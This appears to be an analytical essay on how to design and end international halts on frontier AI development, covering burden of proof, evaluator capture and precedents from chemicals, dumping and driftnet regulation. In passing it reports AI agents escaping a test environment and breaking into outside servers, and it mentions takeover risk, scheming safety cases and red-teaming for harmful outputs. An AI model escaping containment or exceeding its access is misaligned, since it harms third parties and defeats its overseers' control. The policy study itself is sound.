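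Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, has since concluded that such evidence may not come at a convenient time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky calls it a mistake to have imagined a single "risk line" that companies would reach early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. Anthropic spent more than nine months in the "zone of ambiguity" over weapons advice, unable to show either safety or danger. Karnofsky sees this as a reason for a company not to commit to stopping alone. It is also a problem for a treaty with a tripwire, because the evidence that persuades governments may come after development should have stopped.

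Support for slowing down has grown since then. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter that summer asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter did not ask for an immediate halt.

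Governments could also slow development without stopping it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose having companies shift computing power from making models more capable to uses such as safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping the share used for making models more capable at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Nobody would have to prove a particular model safe or dangerous for the cap to apply. The cap wouldn't shorten any of the five steps, but AI would advance less while evaluators and officials worked through them. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use the time to establish a more durable policy.

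### What would count as a reason to restart?

Proposals for a halt usually say much more about starting it than about ending it. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* concentrates on the ending. It imagines a cap on training computation, signed by China and the members of NATO, that rises in steps as the parties meet a series of relaxation conditions. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

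- accuracy: whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it
- preservation of sovereignty: whether a country has a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes
- verifiability: whether everyone can tell when the parties have met the condition
- precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties

Finke also ranks the four in that order of importance, assuming the countries involved take the risk from AI about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. The grades show how hard it is to satisfy all four.

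| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
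| Conditions to be specified later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, gets a high grade for accuracy. But somebody still has to measure that progress. Finke describes a system whose testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers. They often succeeded on individual questions, but nobody succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a relaxation condition had required only that no tester succeed on all ten, the system would have met it after the first test. Finke's own example of a condition is stricter and allows no harmful output.

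The "medium" rating for an absence of incidents seems generous. Incidents with today's models are weak evidence about more capable ones, and Finke notes that someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause incidents on purpose. A global development project would make it easier for governments to control the pace of work, but they would still have to decide when the project could safely go further.

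Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when to end an agreement. Finke looked at nine agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none states criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mainly set out what happens when a country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Finke therefore recommends agreeing on the halt first and the relaxation conditions later. The precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would set the limits from the start and postpone only the conditions for loosening them. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions that deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society.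 If the parties couldn't agree by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

A country could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the treaty acquiring enough chips to catch up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. A longer notice period might leave a signatory bound by the limit while an outsider overtook it.

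### Who gets their way if the parties can't agree?

Under Finke's recommendation, the agreement "should end after 5 years" unless the parties agree to extend it. The natural reading is that the halt ends if they can agree on neither the conditions for relaxing it nor an extension. The burden then falls on whoever wants the halt to continue, even if nobody has shown that development is safe.

Suppose that after five years the US wants to resume development and China doesn't. The US can reject every condition the new organisation proposes, refuse an extension and wait for the treaty to lapse. Finke requires the parties' agreement so that the conditions are neither too lax nor too strict. But a country that wants to resume has little reason to compromise if the treaty lapses when the parties disagree.

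The draft by Scher and colleagues reverses this. It has no expiry date, and raising the limits needs consensus on an executive council that initially consists of the US and China. If the US wants to resume and China doesn't, the halt continues. China then has little reason to compromise and could hold out for a concession unrelated to safety.

Because the draft treaty requires consensus, a single member could block a stricter limit as well as a looser one. The head of the treaty's technical body can lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the whole council approves it.

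Both treaties would let countries withdraw. Under Finke's, a country that leaves can resume development after four months. Under the other draft, leaving would not, in practice, end a country's halt. It must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

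### Halts that never end, and halts that end too soon

A halt can become permanent without anyone choosing that. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last until the conditions around AI are no longer catastrophically dangerous, and suggest several tests for this, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Each test is reasonable, but experts could agree that the record is good and still disagree about whether it applies to systems nobody has built. The halt would then continue for lack of evidence, and the halt itself might prevent anyone from producing that evidence.

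Adding members to the council would make this more likely. If each member has a 70% chance of being convinced that development is safe, and they judge independently, a council of two would approve resumption 49% of the time and a council of five only 17%. The draft provides for a review conference every three years, but the conference can't loosen the limits without the council's consensus. Some people want a halt that can't be lifted, because they believe humanity should never build certain kinds of AI.

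A fixed expiry prevents this, but it can end a halt even if researchers have made no progress on safety. It may also make the restart more dangerous. Finke notes that developers who expect the treaty to lapse could spend the time before then preparing to scale up. Because Finke's treaty limits only computation, algorithms could keep improving. If their efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run five years into the halt would achieve what would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start. Removing the cap all at once could then produce a much larger jump in capability than the one the halt prevented.

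Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. That is a serious objection to a short halt with nothing planned for its end. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts the risk of having to resume early. Under this plan, the US would pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Here, too, development could restart without anyone having shown that it was safe.

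Drafters could reduce the danger of a sudden restart by having the limit rise in small steps when a treaty expires, with time to test the new models after each step. Evaluators would then have a chance to find a problem before the next increase, although under a proof-of-danger rule they would again have to recognise it in time.

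## Who could capture the decision under each rule?

A regulator that knows whether a model is dangerous may still have reasons not to act. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, or of another interested party. The burden of proof determines who benefits when the regulator reports that it found nothing, and therefore who has a reason to influence it.

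### Paying for silence

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry has a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while each consumer loses too little to organise against it. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep new competitors out. By 1971, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier to start since its creation in 1938.

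*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) focuses on what the regulator knows. In its model, Congress can't observe a company's true costs, so it relies on an agency to investigate, which sometimes discovers them and sometimes learns nothing. The agency can't invent a result, but it can hide one by claiming that it found nothing, and Congress can't tell whether the claim is true. The company therefore has a reason to reward the agency for keeping quiet. The reward could be the prospect of a job, a friendly relationship, or an absence of public criticism, but it is rarely a bribe.

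The same model applies to AI if the hidden fact is whether an AI system is safe. Under a proof-of-danger rule, development continues when the agency claims to have found nothing, so developers gain if it hides evidence of danger. Under a proof-of-safety rule, the same claim keeps development stopped, so anyone who wants the halt to continue gains if the agency hides evidence of safety.

If an honest report would cost a company Δ dollars, and the company must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency a benefit worth one dollar, the most it can offer is a benefit worth Δ/(1 + λ). For example, if a halt would cost a developer $1 billion, and secrecy and legal risk make it spend $10 for each $1 that reaches the evaluator, it can still offer a benefit worth $100 million. No public institute could match that with bonuses for honesty. Laffont and Tirole find that the best response to the threat of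 capture is to reduce the interest group's stake in the decision. A treaty could do this by making some halts shorter or narrower, but those halts would give less protection if the model really is dangerous.

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a company may prefer to reward lenient regulators with jobs rather than bribes, because hiring is public and so makes its promise credible to the next regulator. But Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, note that the evidence for this "revolving door" is weak, and that only a small fraction of regulators' staff seek or get jobs in the industry. Moss and Carpenter conclude from more recent research that capture is a matter of degree, and that compelling evidence no longer supports the older view that powerful companies inevitably buy their regulators.

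### Keeping danger unproven

Under a proof-of-danger rule, a developer benefits from delay as well as silence. If its model earns $200 million a month, a three-month dispute over access to records lets it earn another $600 million, even if evaluators eventually prove the model is dangerous.

The developer may also get to choose its own evaluator. Anthropic's draft bill would have let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Without asking anyone to lie, a developer could hire a firm that requests few documents and whose tests rarely find anything. Scholefield and colleagues report a more hopeful view, from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, that competition between private auditors would encourage innovation. That seems likely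 if the auditors compete to find problems, but a developer that pays for its own audit may prefer an auditor that finds few.

Even a demanding evaluator needs access to evidence that isn't public. Jurkovic and colleagues doubted Anthropic's monitoring partly because of examples that the company withheld from the public, so an evaluator with only the public version would have had less reason to object. Anthropic could also veto their review. They made minor changes in response to its comments but didn't change their conclusions.

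METR had better terms for its November review of Anthropic's case on automated research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether anything had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Amodei, who promised this access in September, compared it to how some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The update also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

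Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

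These ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. METR found that the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised a later report in an October review. But neither review could stop a model, so Anthropic had relatively little to lose from them. An evaluator whose finding could trigger a halt would face much more pressure.

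Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

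OpenAI disputes this, saying an investigation found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has good reason to punish careless handling of secrets, but it could use the same policy to discourage inconvenient disclosures. The researchers feared that the company's statements about their dismissal had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

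If employees do say less to evaluators, the developer benefits under a proof-of-danger rule, because evaluators have less evidence to justify a halt. Under a proof-of-safety rule, an evaluator that can't get direct answers can withhold approval, which gives the developer a reason to tell its staff clearly what they may share.

### Writing the evidence of safety

A proof-of-safety rule gives developers a different way to influence the decision, because they write the case that the regulator reads. Agrell and Gautier describe "soft capture", in which a regulator can be captured without any bribe, job offer or threat. In their model, the regulator can pay to produce accurate evidence or pass on less accurate evidence that the company provides for free. The government can see that it has received a report but can't judge its quality, so it pays the regulator the same either way. The regulator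 saves money and the company gets more favourable treatment, without the two needing to make a deal.

One example is the US workplace safety agency. Between 1971 and 2004, the number of workers it covered rose from 58 million to 115 million, while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100. It came to rely on standards written by trade and professional associations. Another example is Sweden's electricity regulator, which endorsed the industry's rules on compensating customers for power cuts. When parliament pressed the regulator to write independent rules, it proposed a version with the structure and payment amounts taken from the industry's rules.

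An AI safety institute with few staff and a tight deadline might do the same with a developer's safety case. Checking the document for mistakes is easier than repeating the experiments behind it, but it can still take months of work, as it did for the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case. Governments can avoid soft capture by paying for independent evidence, but Agrell and Gautier point out that governments may choose to tolerate the capture because avoiding it costs more.

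Still, an approval leaves more of a record than inaction does. A regulator that approves a model has to rely on some argument, and if it publishes the argument, critics can find any flaws in it. Under a proof-of-danger rule, a captured regulator can avoid looking for evidence of danger.

The cost of proving safety can also protect large companies from competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays economist Sam Peltzman's point that established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. If a safety case for an AI model cost $20 million, it would equal 2% of a $1 billion training budget but four times a $5 million one. The problem is worse if a treaty sets a low compute threshold, as many proposals do, than if it covers only the largest training runs, where every developer is already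 rich.

Stigler also found that small companies sometimes benefit from regulation. Under US oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest. But he thought this pattern was typical of industries with many companies, and few companies build frontier models.

An approval agency with few applicants can also become dependent on them. If three companies pay most of the agency's fees, provide most of its evidence and employ most of the people who understand the technology, the agency would find it hard to oppose any of them. It may hesitate to withdraw an approval too, because that would mean admitting a mistake.

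### Who gains if a halt continues?

Companies can use safety rules against each other. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that served two or more railway stations and so competed with the railways. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds. Stigler considered it incontrovertible that the railways had a part in these rules. Similarly, an AI company with an approved model gains from every month that a competitor's better model waits for approval. It could lobby for stricter proof and present this as concern for safety.

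A country that is behind may also want to prolong a halt. Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the US lead over China at about seven months. Under a cap on training computation, the trailing country can keep working up to the limit while the leader waits. Finke also warns that if a halt can end only when a particular state joins a global AI project, that state gains considerable influence over how long the halt lasts.

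Campaigners can influence regulators too. Reiss (2014) notes that scholars have discussed capture by non-governmental organisations. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some AI evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. Gyges makes roughly the opposite complaint, that METR is too close to the companies.

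Laffont and Tirole find that pressure from both companies and campaigners may make regulation worse rather than balance out, because each group wants to hide different facts. If developers suppress evidence of danger and campaigners suppress evidence of safety, the agency reports nothing whichever it finds, and the default applies.

Campaigners would find it hard to suppress evidence of safety, since the developer has its own copy and a strong incentive to publish it. They would be more likely to succeed by influencing the standard of proof, for example by persuading the regulator to ask for another study before it lifts a halt. This form of capture is hard to identify because such a request can be reasonable.

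### Judging your own country's companies

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also creates a conflict of interest, even if nobody tries to influence the institutes. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so a finding of danger would usually harm that country's interests, while much of the benefit would go to other countries.

Suppose a country receives a share c of the benefits that a false halt would delay, and suffers a share h of the harm from a missed danger. If it considers only its own interests, it should halt when

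p > cC/(cC + hH),

where, as before, C is the loss from a false halt and H the loss from a missed danger. If H is 99 times C, the world as a whole should halt when the probability of danger exceeds 1%. A country that gets 60% of the benefits and suffers 5% of the harm should wait until it exceeds about 11%. A rival with 5% of the benefits and 20% of the harm should halt at about 0.25%. Two honest institutes could therefore agree on a 3% chance of danger and still recommend opposite decisions, if each reflects its own country's interests.

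A government can also change what its institute is for. In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, which made the government a potential customer of a company whose models its institute tests.

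The US Commerce Department went further in June 2025, when it turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models for national security risks, but the department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign institute's decision to halt an American model under a treaty might look like such regulation. In September 2025, the center published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The evaluation may well be right, but it doesn't show how the center would treat a leading American company.

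Elected governments are entitled to redirect their institutes, and neither change shows that a company captured an institute. But negotiators can't assume an institute will have the same purpose five years after they sign. The British institute has nevertheless kept publishing unwelcome findings, including evidence about Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real targets. Britain would lose less than the US from a halt to an American model, so it is a more credible judge of Anthropic than of Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

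### Which remedies block which kind of capture?

Each of the main remedies deals with a different means of influence.

| Remedy | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Developers rewarding lenient evaluators with fees | Job offers, other contracts and social ties |
| Random assignment | Developers choosing the least demanding evaluator | Biases that all the evaluators share |
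| Licensing | Unqualified or financially dependent evaluators | Political favouritism by whoever issues licences |
| Access rights | Developers withholding evidence or threatening to end access | Evaluators that don't look hard |
| Foreign or joint review | An institute protecting its own country's companies | Rivals exaggerating danger or stealing secrets |
| Published reasons | Regulators quietly ignoring evidence | Weak reasoning hidden behind redactions |

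Evidence from outside AI suggests that changing who chooses and pays evaluators can make their reports more truthful. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

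AI evaluators cannot recheck a judgement about misalignment as reliably as an auditor in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth, and assigning them at random achieves little if there are only three candidates and they all have friends at the same companies. A government could pay to train more evaluators, but they would need time to become as capable as METR.

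Licensing, which the FRONTIER Act would introduce, could stop auditors from competing by being lenient. But Stigler's argument about entry applies to evaluators as well. Established evaluators might press for requirements that newcomers can't meet. A government that disliked an evaluator's findings could also refuse to renew its licence. An independent licensing body with fixed terms and published criteria would make both harder.

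Access rights would answer Gyges's objection only if the law or treaty gave them to the evaluator, so that a developer couldn't withdraw them after a critical report. The rights would also need to protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions. Drafters could specify what employees may share and with whom, leaving less room for a dispute like the one at OpenAI.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for private auditors to run routine tests and for public bodies with security clearance to handle critical risks. Developers would no longer pay for the most important evaluations, but those evaluations would go to the national institutes whose governments have the most to lose from a halt.

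Joint review could reduce that bias. The British and American institutes have already jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Britain and the US are close allies, and a treaty would need American and Chinese reviewers to examine each other's models. Neither country is likely to show its rival a frontier model's weights. Reviewers from a third country could examine the most sensitive material and report whether the home institute's conclusion follows from it. If they disagreed with the institute, the treaty would still need a rule for whose view prevails.

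Publishing reasons is easier than most of the other remedies. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement, and wants the evidence to be public. Some of that evidence could help attackers or competitors, so a treaty would probably have to allow redactions on terms like those METR obtained in November. Under a proof-of-danger rule, an institute should also have to publish its reasons when it finds no danger. If it has to list the tests it ran, the records it asked for and the ones it didn't receive, outsiders can start to tell whether it looked for danger or avoided looking.

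## What happened when other laws and treaties moved the burden?

No treaty has yet applied a burden of proof to frontier AI, but governments have decades of experience with proof-of-danger and proof-of-safety rules for chemicals, waste dumping and fishing, and in several cases they switched from one to the other. The effects of these switches are hard to isolate because politics and technology changed at the same time. People also mostly understood these hazards better than they understand those of AI.

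### Chemicals in the United States

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, an existing chemical stayed on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showed that it posed an "unreasonable risk". Companies were already selling about 62,000 chemicals when the EPA began its reviews, and they could keep selling them without a review.

The EPA also had to obtain most of the evidence. In *Chemical Regulation*, Stephenson (2006) testified to the Senate for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that this work was costly and slow. The EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. Before it could order a test, it generally had to find that the chemical might be dangerous or that exposure to it was substantial, so it needed some evidence before it could demand more.

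By 1994, according to GAO, the EPA had reviewed the risks of about 2% of existing chemicals and restricted five. Companies labelled much of their data confidential. The EPA thought many of these claims were unnecessary but lacked the resources to challenge most of them. The number of restricted chemicals was still five in 2009. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* concluded that the legal threshold had proved so difficult to meet that it discouraged the EPA from using its powers.

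These figures don't show how many dangerous chemicals the EPA missed. Perhaps most of the 62,000 were harmless, but the EPA couldn't know that after examining only 2% of them, and the rule didn't require anyone else to find out.

Asbestos is a clearer case, because its dangers were well known. In July 1989 the EPA banned most products containing it. The Fifth Circuit overturned the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), leaving mainly a ban on new uses. The act required the EPA to choose the least burdensome restriction that would deal with the risk. The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer, but held that the EPA had not shown that a near-total ban was the least burdensome option. Rothschild (2024) reports that after the ruling the agency never again tried to use the old act to prohibit a chemical's use.

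Nakayama (1992) defended the decision as an example of judges preventing wasteful regulation. It argued that no substance is completely safe or unsafe, so a regulator has to weigh what people lose when they can't use it. That argument is reasonable for asbestos products that exposed few people to the fibres, but it doesn't justify giving up on bans for tens of thousands of other chemicals, as the EPA more or less did.

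The Commerce Department could face the same problem under Anthropic's draft bill, because it would also have to persuade a judge who must weigh the harm of blocking a model. If the EPA couldn't meet a similar demand after decades of medical evidence, Commerce would struggle with a new model that had not yet hurt anyone. However, the EPA lost mainly because its ban was too broad and too expensive. A narrower restriction might have survived, and a court might also uphold an order that suspended one model for 90 days.

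Congress amended the act in 2016. As GAO explains, the EPA now has deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals, starting with a group of ten, and must make a formal determination before a company can manufacture a new one. Previously, a company could go ahead if the EPA had not acted by the end of a review period, normally 90 days.

That changes who suffers when the EPA is short of staff. Under the old default, an overworked EPA let new chemicals through unexamined, but now it holds them up, including any that would replace something worse. In 2023 GAO expected the agency to keep struggling to build the workforce it needed to meet its deadlines. Existing chemicals still stay on the market during their reviews. In March 2024, almost 35 years after its first asbestos ban, the EPA issued a new one on chrysotile, the only kind that US companies still imported.

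An AI treaty that exempted existing models would create less of a backlog, because developers replace their models within months and the most dangerous models are likely to be new. But the exemption would still matter for published weights, which people can keep using and modifying indefinitely.

### "No data, no market" in Europe

The EU took the opposite approach in its REACH regulation, which came into force in 2007. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describes its purpose as shifting the burden of proof from regulators to industry. A company that makes or imports a chemical above a certain volume must register it and submit safety data, on the principle of "no data, no market". Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances by the final registration deadline in 2018.

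The EU received dossiers on thousands of chemicals in 11 years, while the EPA took about three decades to require tests on fewer than 200. But BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations* reports that by the end of 2013 the European Chemicals Agency had checked over 1,000 dossiers and found 69% deficient in at least one respect. The agency had not chosen most of them at random, so the overall rate may have been lower. The European Commission (2019) put the overall rate at a third.

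German officials tried to measure the problem more systematically. Their first screening, summarised in BMUV's *REACH Compliance*, found only one dossier that met every requirement and reached no firm conclusion on 42%. A later, more detailed check, in Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020), counted individual data entries instead of whole dossiers. On average, 45% of the entries complied, 24% did not, and the reviewers couldn't decide about the other 31%, often because a company had given reasons for omitting a study or had used data from a similar chemical.

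These chemicals were still on sale. Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* quotes campaigners who complained that companies received registration automatically, even for deficient dossiers. EEB and HEAL (2022), two of the campaign groups, wanted a deadline after which companies with inadequate dossiers would lose market access. They expected regulators to finish issuing decisions on the relevant dossiers in 2027, 20 years after REACH took effect.

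REACH moved the duty to produce evidence much further than the duty to persuade. A company must submit data, but the authorities still have to find an unacceptable risk before they can restrict an ordinary chemical. Companies do have to make a case for authorisation if they want to keep using certain highly hazardous substances. But a company that applies in time can continue until the European Commission decides, so it benefits from official delays of the kind the Ombudsman has investigated.

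A treaty could repeat this mistake by requiring developers to submit a safety case without making them wait for anyone to accept it. The developer would appear to bear the burden of proof, but could still continue by default.

An AI institute would have far fewer files to check. Twenty reviews a year, each as long as the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, would take about seven people working full time. But the chemical reviewers had an easier task, because they could compare each entry with a standard list of required studies, and the substance did not behave differently when tested. They still couldn't classify 31% of the entries, so a reviewer of a misalignment case, with no agreed list of studies, should expect to be undecided more often.

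### Dumping at sea

Governments can also move the burden by listing what may be allowed instead of what is restricted. The 1972 London Convention banned the dumping of wastes on one list, required special permits for those on another, and allowed the rest under an ordinary permit. Its 1996 Protocol prohibits all dumping except for "possibly acceptable wastes" on a "reverse list", according to *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* from the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. Wastes on this list, which include dredged material and sewage sludge, still need a permit.

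If a factory produced a new toxic waste, the old rules might allow ships to dump it until governments noticed it and added it to the list of banned wastes. Under the Protocol, ships can't dump it unless governments add it to the list of permitted wastes. AI tripwires resemble the old list, since they cover only the dangers that somebody thought of.

A reverse list also blocks good ideas that nobody foresaw. The Protocol did not allow countries to store carbon dioxide under the seabed until governments amended it in 2006. They adopted another amendment in 2009 to let countries export carbon dioxide for storage, but two-thirds of the parties had to ratify it. Ten years later too few had done so, and the parties agreed that countries could apply it provisionally. Anyone who thinks this storage is a safe way to slow climate change will count those years as a false halt.

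It is hard to say how much pollution the reversal prevented, because governments had already amended the old convention to end the dumping of industrial waste by 31 December 1995 before they adopted the Protocol. A list of banned materials can evidently be strict if governments keep adding to it. The Protocol took ten years to come into force. The NUS Centre for International Law counted 54 parties to the Protocol in July 2024, while IMO gives 87 for the older convention, so many governments have stayed with the weaker rule.

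An AI treaty could not wait ten years. A reverse list would also be harder to write for AI. A laboratory can analyse a cargo of waste before the ship leaves port, but a general-purpose model can do many things its developer never intended and may not discover until later.

### A moratorium on driftnets

The closest precedent for a conditional AI halt may be a UN decision about fishing. Driftnets hang vertically in the water and drift with the current, catching dolphins, turtles and seabirds as well as tuna and swordfish. By 1989, some were 48 kilometres long, and more than a thousand vessels used large driftnets on the high seas.

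That December, the UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic driftnet fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (resolution 44/225, 1989) recommended moratoria on such fishing by 30 June 1992. A region could avoid the moratorium, or lift it later, if effective conservation measures were in place to prevent "unacceptable impact". Those measures had to be based on "statistically sound analysis" made jointly by the countries concerned.

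Garcia (1994), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes this as a reversal of the usual burden in fisheries, where managers had to show that fishing was harming a stock before they could restrict it. The Assembly had acted out of concern, without convincing evidence or a scientific consensus. Under a 1990 proposal, the moratorium would have stayed in place unless a joint assessment concluded that a particular fishery had no unacceptable impact. Garcia notes that this would have left other countries free to accept or reject the fishing nations' proof.

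Scientists from several countries studied driftnets together but never agreed on what the results implied. In December 1991, the UN General Assembly noted in resolution 46/215 that countries reviewing the data had "failed to conclude" that driftnets did no serious harm. It therefore called for a global moratorium on driftnet fishing by the end of 1992.

Much of the driftnet fishing did stop. According to EBSCO, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan agreed in 1991 to give up their longest nets in the Pacific, and such nets almost disappeared from the North Pacific. This was quick by the standards of international law, although the resolution was not binding. Scovazzi and Tani (2022) explain in *The Use of Driftnets in the ACCOBAMS Area* that a 1992 US law let the president ban fish imports from countries whose vessels kept using driftnets. Garcia also credits public pressure. Without either kind of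 pressure, changing the burden of proof might have achieved much less.

The moratorium is still in place more than 30 years later, which may well be right given what the nets catch. But the resolution did not specify who would judge the joint analysis, by what date, or how many countries had to accept it. Garcia points out that if the analysis needed consensus, a single country could easily block it. So even a fishery that had solved the problem might never have got the moratorium lifted. AI researchers would face the same difficulty under a halt that ends only when "the experts" agree.

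Compliance has been worse in the Mediterranean. Mongabay's *Seeking swordfish, catching dolphins and whales* (2026) reports that an environmental group documented 843 Moroccan vessels carrying driftnets in August and September 2024. Inspectors have repeatedly found such nets on board but had trouble proving a violation. The regional ban on catching tuna and swordfish with driftnets covers using the nets, not carrying them, and doesn't clearly define a driftnet. Although the UN had moved the burden of proof to the fishing industry, inspectors still had to prove that a vessel had broken the ban.

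The EU wants to ban possession as well, which would be much easier to prove. The same reasoning favours AI rules about objects that inspectors can count. An inspector who finds an undeclared cluster of chips only has to prove that it exists, whereas enforcing a ban on using chips for certain research requires proof of what the chips were used for.

A similar EU proposal failed in 2025 at the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, which decides by consensus. One campaigner told Mongabay that the objections came from the United States. Under the consensus rule, disagreement helped the driftnet fleets by keeping the loophole open. In 1991, disagreement over the evidence had counted against them, because they needed a joint analysis to avoid a moratorium.

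In 1992, the European Community used an expiry date to avoid this kind of deadlock. It limited driftnets to 2.5 kilometres but let some vessels use longer nets until the end of 1993. The exemption would then lapse unless ministers voted by a qualified majority to extend it, in light of evidence that the longer nets posed no ecological risk. The expiry date in Finke's proposed AI treaty would have the opposite effect, because the halt would end if nobody acted.

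The driftnet case is encouraging about speed, but driftnets were an easier problem than AI in important ways. Observers could count dead dolphins, the nets were too large to hide easily, and fishing crews could switch to other gear. A mistaken ban cost some communities their income without giving a rival power a military or economic lead. Wrongly allowing driftnets would have harmed wildlife, perhaps permanently, but Garcia thought it obvious that fishing does not threaten the future of humanity.

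### Who needs the votes for an inspection?

Arms control treaties use voting rules to set defaults between states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another. *Executive Council*, from the OPCW, which implements the convention, explains that the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The council has 41 members, so objectors need 31 votes within 12 hours. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an on-site inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it.

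Suppose 40% of a council's members support an inspection, 40% oppose it and 20% abstain. A chemical weapons inspection would go ahead, because the opponents are far short of the three-quarters needed to block it. A nuclear inspection would not, because it needs 30 votes and has only about 20.

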